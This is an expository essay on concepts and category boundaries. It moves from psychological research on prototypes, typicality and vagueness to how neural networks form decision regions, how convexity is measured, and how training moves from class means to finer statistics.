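# Can neural networks learn concepts with sharp boundaries? Prototypes, borderline cases and the refinement of concepts

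## Prototypes, exemplars, definitions and borderline cases

A category is a set of things that people group under one label, such as fruit or furniture. A concept is what a learner uses to decide what belongs in the category. Philosophers have tried since ancient Greece to say what concepts consist of, and psychologists began studying the question with experiments in the twentieth century. Since the late 1980s, researchers have also asked it about artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn to sort things from examples.

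Almost everyone would readily say that an apple is a fruit and a hammer is not, but the tomato is harder. Botanists count it as a fruit because it grows from the flower's ovary and holds the seeds, while cooks treat it as a vegetable. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, used lists of 20 fruits and 20 vegetables, ordered from best example to worst according to people's ratings. The tomato ranked 19th among the fruits, just ahead of the olive, and 12th among the vegetables. Someone could know a great deal about apples, oranges and bananas and still not know how to classify a tomato. We therefore cannot tell from a good score on apples whether a learner, human or machine, has learned where the category ends or only what its central members are like.

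### Three accounts of how a concept sorts cases

On the oldest account, a concept is a definition. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, give the stock example: a bachelor is an adult, male and unmarried. Each condition is necessary (nothing can be a bachelor without meeting it), and together they are sufficient (anything that meets them all is a bachelor). The concept's boundary is therefore exactly as sharp as its conditions. Courts use definitions of this kind. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, recalls sitting on a London jury that could convict a man of receiving stolen goods only if he had the property, someone had previously stolen it, and he knew it was stolen.

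People can rarely give a definition of an everyday word, and a single counterexample (a case that the proposed definition sorts wrongly) is enough to refute one. Rosch and Mervis looked for defining conditions directly. They gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list the attributes of things drawn from six categories, with 20 items in each. In four of the categories exactly one attribute held for all 20 items, and in the other two none did. For fruit the one shared attribute was "you eat it", which doesn't distinguish fruit from other foods such as bread.

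The items' attributes did overlap. One fruit shares its sweetness with a second and its peel with a third, a pattern that the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had called family resemblance. Rosch and Mervis scored each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then added up the scores of each item's attributes. The items with high totals were mostly the ones that people had rated as the best examples.

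That result fits a second account, in which a learner compares a new thing with a prototype, the central point of the category. Smith and Medin (1981) describe such a representation as a single summary, usually abstracted from particular instances, that need not match any possible instance. The idea came from a laboratory task that involved no words. Hampton recounts that in the 1960s Michael Posner and Steven Keele made two patterns of nine randomly placed dots, then assigned distorted versions to class A or class B according to which original they resembled more. People learned the classes fairly easily and later classified the two originals without difficulty, although they had never seen them in training.

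On the exemplar account, the learner stores individual examples instead of a summary, and puts a new item in the category whose stored examples are most similar to it. This usually gives the same answer as the prototype account near the middle of a category, since an item close to the average is usually close to many members too. The two accounts are more likely to disagree at the edges. In *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization*, Stewart and Chater tested an item exactly halfway between the nearest examples of two categories, one tightly bunched and the other spread out. A learner who adds up similarities to stored examples should favour the tight category, because more of its members are close to the item. The spread-out category should win if the learner takes account of how much each category varies, because outlying items are more likely in it. People chose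 the tight category under ordinary conditions but the spread-out one when the experimenters made the difference in spread more obvious, which suggests that the same examples can lead a learner to different boundaries.

People also learn in different ways. According to Hampton, when learners in laboratory studies see one example after another, some test hypotheses about a rule, some memorise the category of each example and judge new ones by resemblance, and others learn nothing.

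### Evidence that membership comes in degrees

Both similarity accounts predict that some members of a category will be better examples of it than others, and Rosch's work in the 1970s strongly supported that prediction. People largely agree when they rate how typical an item is. They also recognise typical items faster, learn them sooner and remember them better.

While those findings concern members of a category, the linguist William Labov studied the boundary between categories. He showed people line drawings of cup-like vessels that varied in width relative to depth and asked them to name each one. As the vessels got wider, people gradually switched from "cup" to "bowl", with mixed answers in between. They switched at narrower widths when Labov asked them to imagine the vessel full of mashed potatoes than when they imagined coffee in it.

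Mixed answers from a group are weak evidence by themselves that a concept has no sharp boundary, because each person might draw one in a slightly different place. If 60 people in 100 call chess a sport, perhaps all 100 are unsure, or perhaps 60 are convinced that it is and 40 that it isn't. *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978) helps distinguish these possibilities. Thirty Princeton undergraduates answered yes or no to 540 pairs of an item and a category, then did so again some weeks later. They agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. On items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often reversed their own answers.

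McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, which have no clear line between members and non-members. *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) qualifies this conclusion by noting that the students contradicted themselves less often than they contradicted each other, so some of the disagreement came from stable differences between people and the rest from individuals changing their answers.

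### Atypical members and borderline cases

Atypical items are easily confused with borderline cases. Atypicality is distance from the prototype, and an item can be far from the prototype while its membership in the category is beyond dispute. A penguin is an atypical bird because it does not fly and looks little like a robin, but nobody who knows what a penguin is doubts that it is a bird. A borderline case is an item whose membership competent judges find unclear or disagree about, such as bookends in the category of furniture.

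The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used the penguin to argue against prototype theory. Robins and penguins are equally birds, but robins are more typical birds, so they concluded that membership and typicality must be determined by different things. Hampton replied with the threshold model, in which a person judges how similar an item is to the concept and counts it as a member if the similarity passes a cut-off. Typicality ratings keep rising with similarity, whereas membership rises only around the cut-off and then stays level. A single scale can therefore determine both, as it does in an exam where students with marks of 60 and 95 have equally passed but get different grades.

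Hampton gives a formula for the idea. Let S be an item's similarity to the concept, and let L and H be the lower and upper limits of the borderline region, with the cut-off at its midpoint. The degree of membership M is then:

- 0 when S is below L
- 2 × ((S − L) / (H − L))² between L and the midpoint
- 1 − 2 × ((H − S) / (H − L))² between the midpoint and H
- 1 when S is above H

In an invented example where L = 4 and H = 6 on a ten-point scale, a robin at 9 and a penguin at 7 both have M = 1. An item at 5 has M = 0.5, and one at 4.5 has M = 0.125.

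M corresponds roughly to the share of yes verdicts, and the curve slopes because the cut-off varies slightly between people and occasions. Each judgement may use a definite cut-off, with everything above it in the category and everything below it out, and the smooth curve appears when a researcher pools many such judgements. A smooth curve in pooled data is therefore not enough to show that the concept itself is blurred.

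Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, had already tested the model on McCloskey and Glucksberg's results, using 482 items from 17 categories. After a correction for differences between the lists, typicality alone accounted for about 86% of the variation in how often people accepted an item as a category member. Easy cases inflate this figure (no one thinks a car is an animal), so he repeated the calculation on the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people had accepted. The correlation between predicted and observed acceptance fell from 0.93 to 0.85, which is still high.

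People accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit more often than their typicality predicted, and whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often. Hampton's explanation is that people rely more on appearance when they rate typicality, and more on a thing's underlying nature when they decide whether it belongs to the category. The model can account for this if "similarity" covers hidden properties such as parentage and anatomy as well as appearance, but defining similarity so broadly makes the model harder to refute.

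Lance Rips, another psychologist, raised a different objection. He asked people to picture a round object halfway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they could imagine. Most judged it more similar to the quarter, but most also judged it more likely to be a pizza. Hampton answers that the two concepts have different cut-offs, since a small deviation disqualifies a quarter and pizzas come in all sizes. This is reasonable, but it implies that knowing a category's prototype is not enough to know its boundary. A learner has to get the cut-off from somewhere else, such as the range of examples it has met.

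There is also evidence against the view that a hidden rule determines what belongs to a concept. Hampton told people about an animal whose parents were zebras but which, after an experimental diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third said it was really a zebra. He does exclude concepts with explicit definitions from prototype theory. A woman is a grandmother if she is the mother of a parent, whether or not she has white hair and a rocking chair.

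### Vagueness

A word is vague when it has borderline cases and no clear point at which it stops applying. "Tall" is the usual example. A man one metre in height is not tall, and adding a tenth of a millimetre cannot make him tall. Repeating that step 10,000 times leads to the conclusion that a man of two metres is not tall either. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, and every solution has drawbacks. Adding a middle zone where "tall" is neither true nor false doesn't fully solve the problem, because the zone needs edges of its own, and those look just as vague.

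Some philosophers, most famously Timothy Williamson, accept the conclusion that most people find incredible, that there is an exact height at which a man becomes tall, though nobody can know what it is. On this view, borderline cases reflect ignorance, and a judge who wavers over bookends is unsure about a fact. The psychological findings cannot decide between this view and its rivals, because they show only how people judge cases, and those judgments would look the same whether or not a hidden boundary existed. Hampton explicitly sets the metaphysical question aside. The question has some practical importance for machines, because it affects whether a sharp boundary learned from human labels could be a discovery of one that already existed.

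### Concepts as regions in a network

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by their weights, adds them up, and passes on a number based on the sum. To train the network, a programmer repeatedly feeds it examples, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and uses an algorithm to adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error.

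A network's hidden units, those between input and output, respond to each input with a pattern of activity. If there are 80 of them, the pattern is a list of 80 numbers, which can be treated as a point in an 80-dimensional space that machine-learning researchers call a feature space. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed in 1989 that a trained network's concepts are regions of this space. One of his examples was a network that distinguished the sonar echoes of undersea mines from those of rocks. Training had divided its space in two, with a prototypical mine somewhere in the middle of one part and a prototypical rock in the middle of the other. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, draw the general case as an irregular surface dividing a space, with the prototype of one concept on each side.

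The picture fits the psychology fairly well. An atypical member of a category is a point far from the centre of its region, and a doubtful member is a point near the region's boundary. A point can be far from the centre without being near the boundary, so a penguin can be an atypical bird and still clearly be a bird. But Churchland himself focused on the centres. He even treated explanation as the activation of a prototype. On his account, we understand a puzzling event when our representation of it falls in the region of a familiar kind.

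Early evidence from working networks had the same emphasis. Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski (1990), in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, describe NETtalk, a network of 309 units and 18,629 weights that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds without being given rules of pronunciation or told about vowels. Researchers recorded the activity of its 80 hidden units for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, and found the vowels clustered in one part of the space and the consonants in another. Every network they analysed had this arrangement, whatever its starting weights. Before looking for clusters, however, they averaged the activity over all the words that contained a given pairing. The averages show where the centres of the clusters lie, but not how far individual words were from those centres or how near they came to a neighbouring cluster.

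## How a network divides its inputs, and what "sharp" can mean

Paul Churchland's picture of concepts as regions of feature space leaves out how a network assigns a label to a point in that space. Most classifiers do this in the same few steps.

### From an input to a label

The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The hidden layers turn that list into another list, the features, which are the activations of the last hidden layer. The final layer then computes a score for each class, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If the features are z₁, z₂ and so on, the score of class k is:

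aₖ = wₖ₁z₁ + wₖ₂z₂ + … + bₖ

Next, the softmax function converts the scores of all n classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(aₖ) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + … + exp(aₙ))

Finally, the program reports the label with the highest p.

Suppose a network sorts photographs of food into fruit, vegetables and bread, and gives a tomato scores of 2, 1.5 and −1. Softmax turns these into about 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, so the label is "fruit". If we double the scores, the outputs become about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002. The network looks more confident, but the label is the same, because softmax never changes the order of the scores. People usually read the outputs as probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that labels with p = 0.6 are right 60% of the time.

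### Three meanings of "sharp"

People may mean any of three things when they call a boundary sharp. A classifier is decisive if it gives every input exactly one label. It is steep if its confidence changes quickly as inputs cross the boundary. Its boundary is well placed if it lies where the category ends.

A single unit is enough to show the difference. With two classes, softmax reduces to a logistic function of the gap between the two scores. Take a unit that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and computes the probability of class A as:

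p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − 0.5)))

With k = 10, p is 0.27 at x = 0.4 and 0.73 at x = 0.6. With k = 100, p is almost 0 at x = 0.4 and almost 1 at x = 0.6. The boundary is at x = 0.5 in both cases, because p equals one half there whatever the value of k. Both versions are also equally decisive, since each labels every input above 0.5 as A and every input below it as B, with a tie only at x = 0.5.

Now suppose that class A really begins at 0.55. Both versions wrongly label an input at 0.54 as A, the gentle one with p = 0.60 and the steep one with p = 0.98. Steepness has increased the confidence in the wrong label without correcting it. It is also easy to produce, since multiplying the final layer's weights and constants by ten makes any network steeper without changing its labels.

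A designer can make the system less decisive by having it answer "unclear" unless one class reaches, say, 0.9. With k = 10 the unclear zone then runs from about 0.28 to 0.72, and with k = 100 from about 0.48 to 0.52. Either way the zone has exact edges, which is the same difficulty philosophers met when they added a middle zone to "tall".

For some categories, what counts as a well-placed boundary is obvious. *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (Petersen and Voigtlaender, 2017) gives the example of predicting whether a material will break under a known stress. The material either breaks or stays intact, and an engineer who wants to load it as heavily as possible without breaking it needs to know the exact stress at which it breaks.

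Bookends are harder to classify because people disagree about whether they are furniture. Mathematicians who study classification often settle such cases by convention. García and Petersen (2024), in *High-dimensional classification problems with Barron regular boundaries under margin conditions*, define the true class as all the inputs for which the probability of a "yes" label is at least one half. If 51% of judges would call an item furniture, it belongs to the class, and if 49% would, it doesn't. A learner that follows this rule makes the fewest errors on average, so the rule is a good target. But the exact boundary comes from choosing one half as the cut-off, so even if a network reproduced it perfectly, that would not show that the concept of furniture has a sharp boundary.

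### How a continuous network can have an abrupt boundary

Many modern networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise. A network that combines any number of ReLUs has a continuous output, which can rise steeply but can't jump from 0 outside a class to 1 inside it, as an ideal classifier's output does.

Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2020) note in *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary* that a ReLU network cannot be close everywhere to a function that jumps from 0 to 1, because the network's output changes continuously. Between 0 and 1 the output must pass through one half, where it is off by one half whether the correct value is 0 or 1. They measure error by how much of the input space the two functions disagree on, and this error can be made as small as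 we like.

Two ReLUs are enough in one dimension. Consider:

max(0, k(x − 0.5) + 0.5) − max(0, k(x − 0.5) − 0.5)

The output is 0 until just before x = 0.5, then climbs in a straight line to 1 just after it and stays there. The climb is 1/k wide, so with k = 1,000 the output differs from the ideal on only a thousandth of the interval from 0 to 1. If the program then reports "A" whenever the output is at least one half, the label switches abruptly at exactly x = 0.5, even though the output is continuous.

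With more inputs, the boundary is a curve or surface, and the network has to reproduce its shape. Caragea and colleagues describe each small piece of the boundary by a function that gives its height in one direction from the other coordinates. One part of the network approximates that function, another compares the result with the input's actual height using a steep ramp like the one above, and a third joins the pieces.

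Approximation theorists ask how large such a network must be. Petersen and Voigtlaender considered functions that are smooth apart from jumps along smooth surfaces. Let d be the number of inputs, β the smoothness of the boundary (roughly, how many times one can differentiate it), and ε the error, measured as the square root of the average squared difference. They built networks with a fixed number of layers and at most

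c · ε^(−2(d − 1)/β)

nonzero weights, where c does not depend on ε. They also proved that no smaller rate of growth is enough for every function of this kind, provided that each weight takes up only a modest number of bits.

The d − 1 appears because the boundary of a d-dimensional region has d − 1 dimensions. When β = 2, halving the error doubles the number of weights for two inputs and multiplies it by 512 for ten. For a small image of a handwritten digit, which has 784 pixels, the factor is 2 to the power 783, and no computer could store that many weights.

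Real networks classify such images easily, so real boundaries must be simpler than the worst case. The label may depend on the input only through a few smooth features, a case Petersen and Voigtlaender analysed. If five features determine the label, d becomes 5 in the formula, and halving the error takes 16 times as many weights instead of 2 to the power 783 times as many.

Caragea and colleagues instead required the boundary to be locally of "Barron type", which limits how much it can wiggle at fine scales. When inputs are spread evenly, networks with three hidden layers and on the order of N neurons can then approximate the class with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the neurons halves the error. The number of input variables, d, affects only a multiplying factor, which grows like a power of d instead of exponentially. The result requires that inputs not crowd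 too densely around surfaces of the boundary's type. They show that without some such condition, no useful rate of improvement holds in general.

The latest extension, *Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures* (Kinn and Petersen, 2026), covers a much wider family of regions. Regions defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities can qualify if there is a limit on the number of pieces and the pieces have smooth enough boundaries. The required network size grows at the same rate as in the 2017 result, so the dimension is still in the exponent.

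### The shapes of the regions

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors made convexity central to his theory of conceptual spaces, in which the dimensions are qualities such as size, sweetness or pitch, objects are points, and concepts are regions. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (Lieto, Chella and Frixione, 2017) presents these spaces as a level of representation between symbols and neural networks.

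Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts, the ones people pick up without much instruction, are convex. If two things are apples, anything between them in the relevant qualities should be an apple too. A learner could then generalise from a few examples by filling in the space between them. Combining two convex concepts with "and" gives another convex concept, but combining them with "or" may not.

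Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, repeat a textbook proof that the decision regions in the last layer's features are always convex. Suppose a network labels two points "fruit", with fruit and vegetable scores of 3 and 1 at one point and 2 and 1.5 at the other. Scores are weighted sums of the features, so they change at a constant rate along the line between the points, and halfway along it they are 2.5 and 1.25. A class with the highest score at both ends of the line therefore has the highest score everywhere on it.

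The earlier layers can bend and fold the space, so the same region may have a quite different shape in the space of raw inputs. For example, a network might label a room "uncomfortable" from its temperature x. Two ReLUs, max(0, x − 20) and max(0, 20 − x), add up to the distance from 20 °C, and the network applies the label if this distance is more than 5. The uncomfortable region is a single interval of distances, but it covers two separate ranges of temperature, one below 15 °C and one above 25 °C. Exact rules such as parity, which depends on whether a count is odd or even, can split a class into a great many parts.

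Some networks cannot fold the space in this way. *Implicit Hypersurface Approximation Capacity in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes a result about networks in which no layer is wider than the input or the layer before it. Each decision region of such a network is connected if the network uses certain kinds of unit and its weights discard no more dimensions than the narrowing requires. A network that meets these conditions could not learn the two-sided concept of an uncomfortable room, however many examples it received.

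A learner that assigns each item to the nearest prototype also has convex regions, called Voronoi cells. The points equally close to two prototypes form a flat surface halfway between them, and each cell contains the points on its prototype's side of all such surfaces. The squared distance from a point x to a prototype q is |x|² − 2x·q + |q|². Since |x|² is the same for every prototype, the nearest prototype is the one with the highest value of 2x·q − |q|². This value is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x plus a constant, the same kind of score that a network's final layer computes.

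A learner can therefore rely entirely on prototypes and still be completely decisive. Its weakness is that it always puts the boundary halfway between prototypes. People did not follow this rule when they judged that a round object midway in size between a quarter and a pizza was probably a pizza. A network's final layer has adjustable constants that can move the boundary nearer to one side. However, networks that have trained for a very long time come close to a nearest-prototype rule, with the average of each class as its prototype. Convex regions in the last layer are not evidence of such a rule, because every classifier with this kind of final layer has them.

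### Measuring convexity in trained networks

Nothing guarantees convexity in the earlier layers, so researchers have to measure it. Tětková and colleagues used two methods. To measure Euclidean convexity, they took pairs of inputs that a network gave the same label and marked ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their activations at a chosen layer. They then fed those points through the remaining layers and counted how many still got that label.

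Graph convexity allows for the possibility that real data lie along a curved surface, where a straight line would pass through places that no real input occupies. The researchers linked each data point to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest route through these links between two members of a class, and calculated the share of intermediate points that belonged to the class. A class in two separate clumps may pass the straight-line test but fail the graph test, because the shortest route between the clumps may run through another class.

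They applied both measures to five networks, each for a different kind of data. Each network had first learned general patterns from data without class labels, a stage called pretraining. To get labels from a pretrained network, the researchers trained only a final layer and left the rest frozen. They compared this version with a fine-tuned one, in which training on the labels also adjusted the earlier layers. Both kinds of convexity were well above what random labels would give, and fine-tuning generally increased them.

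They also tested whether a class's convexity before fine-tuning predicts the network's recall afterwards, which is the share of the class's members that it labels correctly. Across all the data, the correlation was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. Both correlations are statistically reliable but small. At 0.24, convexity accounts for about 6% of the variation in recall.

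The table shows how much the relationship differs between kinds of data. Its last column gives the share of variation in recall that a straight-line fit to graph convexity accounts for. These figures come from the supplement to the published version, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025).

| Data | Classes | Accuracy with earlier layers frozen | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Variation in recall accounted for |
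|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 46.8% | 83.6% | 7% |
| Movement recorded at the wrist | 4 | 72.2% | 77.0% | 69% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 64% | 99.9% | 1% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 60% | 68.9% | 12% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 85.3% | 93.5% | 18% |

The 69% for movement comes from only four classes, and four points can fall near a line by chance. The fine-tuned network got nearly all the spoken digits right, so there was almost no variation in accuracy to predict. The photographs are the best test because they have 1,000 classes, and there the relationship is weak. It may not be causal either. Zebras, for example, look so distinctive that a network might form a tidy region for them early on and recognise them well later, without the first causing the second.

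*Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, describes fine-tuning as making a network's regions more convex and "sharpening its boundaries". The experiments support the claim about convexity, but confidence can change either steeply or gradually at the edge of a convex region. The scores also don't measure whether the edge is in the right place, because the researchers defined each region by the network's own labels. A network that called every tomato a vegetable would not score lower on either measure as long as its vegetable region was convex.

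Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues found that the convexity of concept regions in image networks correlates with how well the networks' representations agree with people's behaviour (*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, 2025).

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, have often treated a concept as a direction in feature space. An input has more of the concept the further it lies in that direction, and there is no edge where the concept begins or ends. Fel, Wang and colleagues started from this assumption in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) and extracted 32,000 such directions from DINOv2, an image network that learned without labels. Some of the patterns they found fitted the assumption poorly, so they propose that concepts in DINOv2 are convex regions around landmark points, such as a typical rabbit among animals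 or brown among colours. If they are right, some concepts inside networks have boundaries even before anyone adds a layer that assigns labels. Some signs support this proposal, but it is still a hypothesis.

### Finding the boundary from examples

A large enough network can therefore represent a sharp boundary of almost any reasonable shape. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, separates this from the question of whether the network will learn the right boundary. Approximation theory describes what networks can represent before any training. Other branches study which solution training reaches and why that solution works on new inputs.

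Several of the approximation papers also estimate how many labelled examples a learner needs. For Kinn and Petersen's family of regions, with evenly spread inputs and correct labels, the expected share of mistakes after N examples shrinks at least about as fast as N^(−m/(m + d − 1)). Here m is the smoothness of the boundary and d is the number of inputs. With m = 2, halving this bound takes about three times as many examples for two inputs and about 45 times as many for ten.

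Learning is much faster if few inputs lie near the boundary. García and Petersen express this as a margin condition, under which the share of inputs within a distance r of the boundary is at most C·r^γ for some constant C. Halving the distance halves this limit when γ = 1 but divides it by 64 when γ = 6, which leaves the neighbourhood of the boundary nearly empty. For Barron-type boundaries, they prove that the error with N training examples shrinks roughly as N^(−γ/(2 + γ)). Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many examples when γ = 1, but only about two and a half times as many when γ = 6. In simulations with 3, 50 and 784 inputs, the last using images of handwritten digits, test error fell at close to the predicted rate.

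This is a reason to expect high accuracy, but less of a reason to expect the boundary to be in the right place. The error in these theorems is an average over inputs as they normally occur. If almost none of those inputs lie near the boundary, a learner can misplace it by some distance and still rarely make a mistake. For example, a network may classify fruit almost perfectly by this measure while getting most tomatoes and olives wrong, if those are rare in the test.

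The theorems also assume that the learner finds the network that best fits its examples, out of all networks of a suitable size. Real training adjusts the weights in small steps and is not guaranteed to find that network. Even a perfect fit can leave the position of the boundary undecided. If the logistic unit is trained on one example of class B at 0.2 and one of class A at 0.8, it labels both correctly whether its boundary is at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Which boundary it learns depends on how the network is built and trained.

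## How training moves the boundary, from class averages to the nearest examples

A network usually starts training with small random weights. While the weights are small, its boundary depends mainly on the average of each class, to which every member contributes. If training continues after the network has sorted all its examples correctly, the weights keep growing and the boundary comes to depend on the few examples closest to it.

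For example, suppose class A is {0, 1, 2, 5} and class B is {6, 12, 12, 14}. The class means are 2 and 11, so a learner that assigns each item to the class with the nearer mean puts the boundary at 6.5 and wrongly sorts the item at 6 into class A. The maximum-margin boundary is the one that sorts every training example correctly and lies as far as possible from the nearest ones. Here it is at 5.5, halfway between the items at 5 and 6, which are called its support vectors.

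If we change one of the 12s to 20, the midpoint of the means moves to 7.5, but the maximum-margin boundary stays where it is. If we instead change the 5 to 3, the midpoint moves only to 6.25, but the maximum-margin boundary moves one unit, to 4.5.

### Why the same training rule favours different examples

The logistic unit now has class B above its boundary and class A below it. Gradient descent, the usual algorithm for adjusting the weights, moves them in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss (the measure of error). With the logistic loss, the usual choice for this unit, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the unit still gives to the wrong label.

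The table shows that probability for three of the eight items when the boundary is at 5.5.

| Steepness k | Item at 6 | Item at 2 | Item at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.0009 | 0.000002 |
| 10 | 0.007 | less than 10⁻¹⁵ | less than 10⁻²⁸ |

When the weights are small, the unit gives every item a probability near one half, so all the items pull on the boundary with similar strength and the combined pull of each class depends on its mean. If we subtract the overall average of 6.5 from all eight numbers and start from weights of zero, the first step of gradient descent puts the boundary exactly midway between the class means. When the weights are large, the unit classifies the typical items with near certainty, and only the items nearest the boundary still have much effect.

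### A single neuron starts with the class means

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, worked out the early part of this process for one neuron. Its output is σ(λ), where λ is a weighted sum of the inputs and σ is an S-shaped function. The two classes are equally common and have labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the inputs average zero overall. The loss is the squared difference between output and label, so the weights change in proportion to the average, over all examples, of:

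(y − σ(λ)) · σ′(λ) · x

Here σ′ is the slope of σ. While the weights are small, λ is small, so we can expand this expression in powers of λ and study it one term at a time.

The first term does not depend on λ. It reduces to the average of y times x, which is half of m, the difference between the two class means, so the weights grow in the direction of m. The neuron's boundary is perpendicular to its weights and passes through the origin, which in this set-up lies midway between the class means. At this stage, the neuron therefore assigns each input to the nearer class mean, as a prototype learner would.

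The next term contains λ multiplied by x, and its average depends on products of pairs of inputs. These products reflect both the distance between the classes and the scatter within them. The scatter changes the direction of the weights, while the distance only adds another multiple of m. The weights settle in the direction C⁻¹m, where C is the covariance matrix within the classes, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. This rule is called Fisher's linear discriminant.

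Suppose two kinds of fruit differ by one unit in average size and one unit in average sweetness. Within each kind, size and sweetness are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. The first rule gives size and sweetness equal weight. Fisher's rule divides each difference by the variance, so size gets a weight of 0.25 and sweetness a weight of 1. Atypical members now affect the boundary, because a few unusually large or small fruits are enough to raise the variance of size and lower its weight.

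The term after that adds no new information about the data, but the next one introduces products of four inputs. Refinetti and colleagues isolated the part of these products that means and covariances can't account for. This part is zero for Gaussian (bell-shaped) data. It was not zero for their test data, which were spread evenly over two rectangles, and it turned the neuron's weights towards the ideal boundary.

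In their simulation, the weights first lined up with m, moved towards Fisher's discriminant by about step 8,000, and then went beyond it. The boundary remained a straight line throughout, but the neuron used increasingly detailed information about its examples to place it. A neuron trained on Gaussian data with the same means and covariances stopped at Fisher's discriminant.

### The same order in deep networks

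The derivation does not extend even to a network with two layers, so Refinetti and colleagues tested larger networks by experiment. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds, ships and trucks, and made three artificial copies of the training set. The first consisted of random images with the same mean and covariance as each class, which look nothing like birds or ships. The second came from image generators trained separately on each class, and the third came from a more realistic generator. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on each copy and tested it on real photographs.

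For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the Gaussian images was as accurate on real photographs as one trained on real photographs. The network trained on the second copy matched that accuracy for about 1,000 steps, and the network trained on the third for about 2,000. At 128 images a step, 50 steps cover only 6,400 images, so the stage in which means and covariances are enough is short. The researchers found the same order in several other kinds of network, including one pretrained on a much larger set of photographs. They called this tendency the distributional simplicity bias and conjectured that it holds for any neural network trained by gradient descent on a classification task.

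Two equally accurate networks may have different boundaries, because they could make their mistakes on different photographs. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) used a more direct test. They trained networks only on real photographs, then showed them photographs from one class with the statistics of another "grafted" on. The edit gives the airplane pictures as a group, say, the mean and covariance of the truck pictures, while changing each picture as little as possible. If a network relies only on means and covariances, it should classify the edited airplanes as trucks.

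The networks largely did so. After 1,024 training steps, a ConvNeXt network assigned more than 40% of the edited pictures to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with 10% by chance. The effect later faded, often to below chance, as the networks began to use finer detail. People are not fooled this way. A simpler edit to make a picture of a Pekinese dog match the goldfish class turned the fur slightly red and the grass a little darker, but the picture still obviously showed a dog.

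Belrose and colleagues also generated images by drawing each pixel independently from the values it takes in a class. On some datasets, networks early in training classified this coloured noise more accurately than they classified real pictures. A network at this stage has something like a very crude prototype, made of average pixel values. A bird in front of green leaves may therefore be atypical merely because most bird pictures in the dataset have a blue background.

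### Tests from 2025 and 2026

If networks begin with class means, removing the differences between those means should slow learning. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) edited three image datasets so that every class had the same average image, while otherwise changing the images as little as possible. Every type of network they tried learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss, and making the networks wider barely helped. Networks therefore benefit from class means as well as learning them first.

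Removing differences in covariance too gave less clear results. Simple networks learned more slowly still. Two modern types of network also did poorly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss fell sharply and ended up lower than on the original pictures. This appears to be due to a flaw in the method, because the edit differed from class to class and left traces in the finer statistics that these networks learned to use. The experiment firmly supports the claim about means but gives much weaker support to the claim about covariances.

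*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) separated simple from complex information in another way. Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). For images whose statistics are the same everywhere, such as patches of cloth, the amplitudes determine how pairs of pixels vary together, while the phases carry information about edges. The researchers trained a small network to tell cotton from lace, then tested it on patches that combined the amplitudes of one fabric with the phases of the other. At first the swap made no difference, so the network was using only amplitudes. Later its performance on the swapped patches fell.

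They also asked how long the second stage takes to arrive. If the amplitudes carry no structure, a single neuron needs on the order of N³ examples to start using the phases of an input with N pixels. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, that is about 17 million. In natural images, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones. This pattern reduces the requirement to roughly N examples, even when it is the same in both classes and so can't help tell them apart. The order in which a network learns may therefore be quite general, but the delay between stages depends heavily on the data.

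The bias also appears outside classifiers. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained an image generator to remove noise from photographs. For about the first 1,000 steps, it did equally well on real photographs and on Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance. Language models show a similar pattern. Belrose and colleagues found that models in the Pythia family first became good at predicting text generated from the frequencies of single words or word fragments, and then at predicting text generated from the frequencies of pairs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still presents this order as established.

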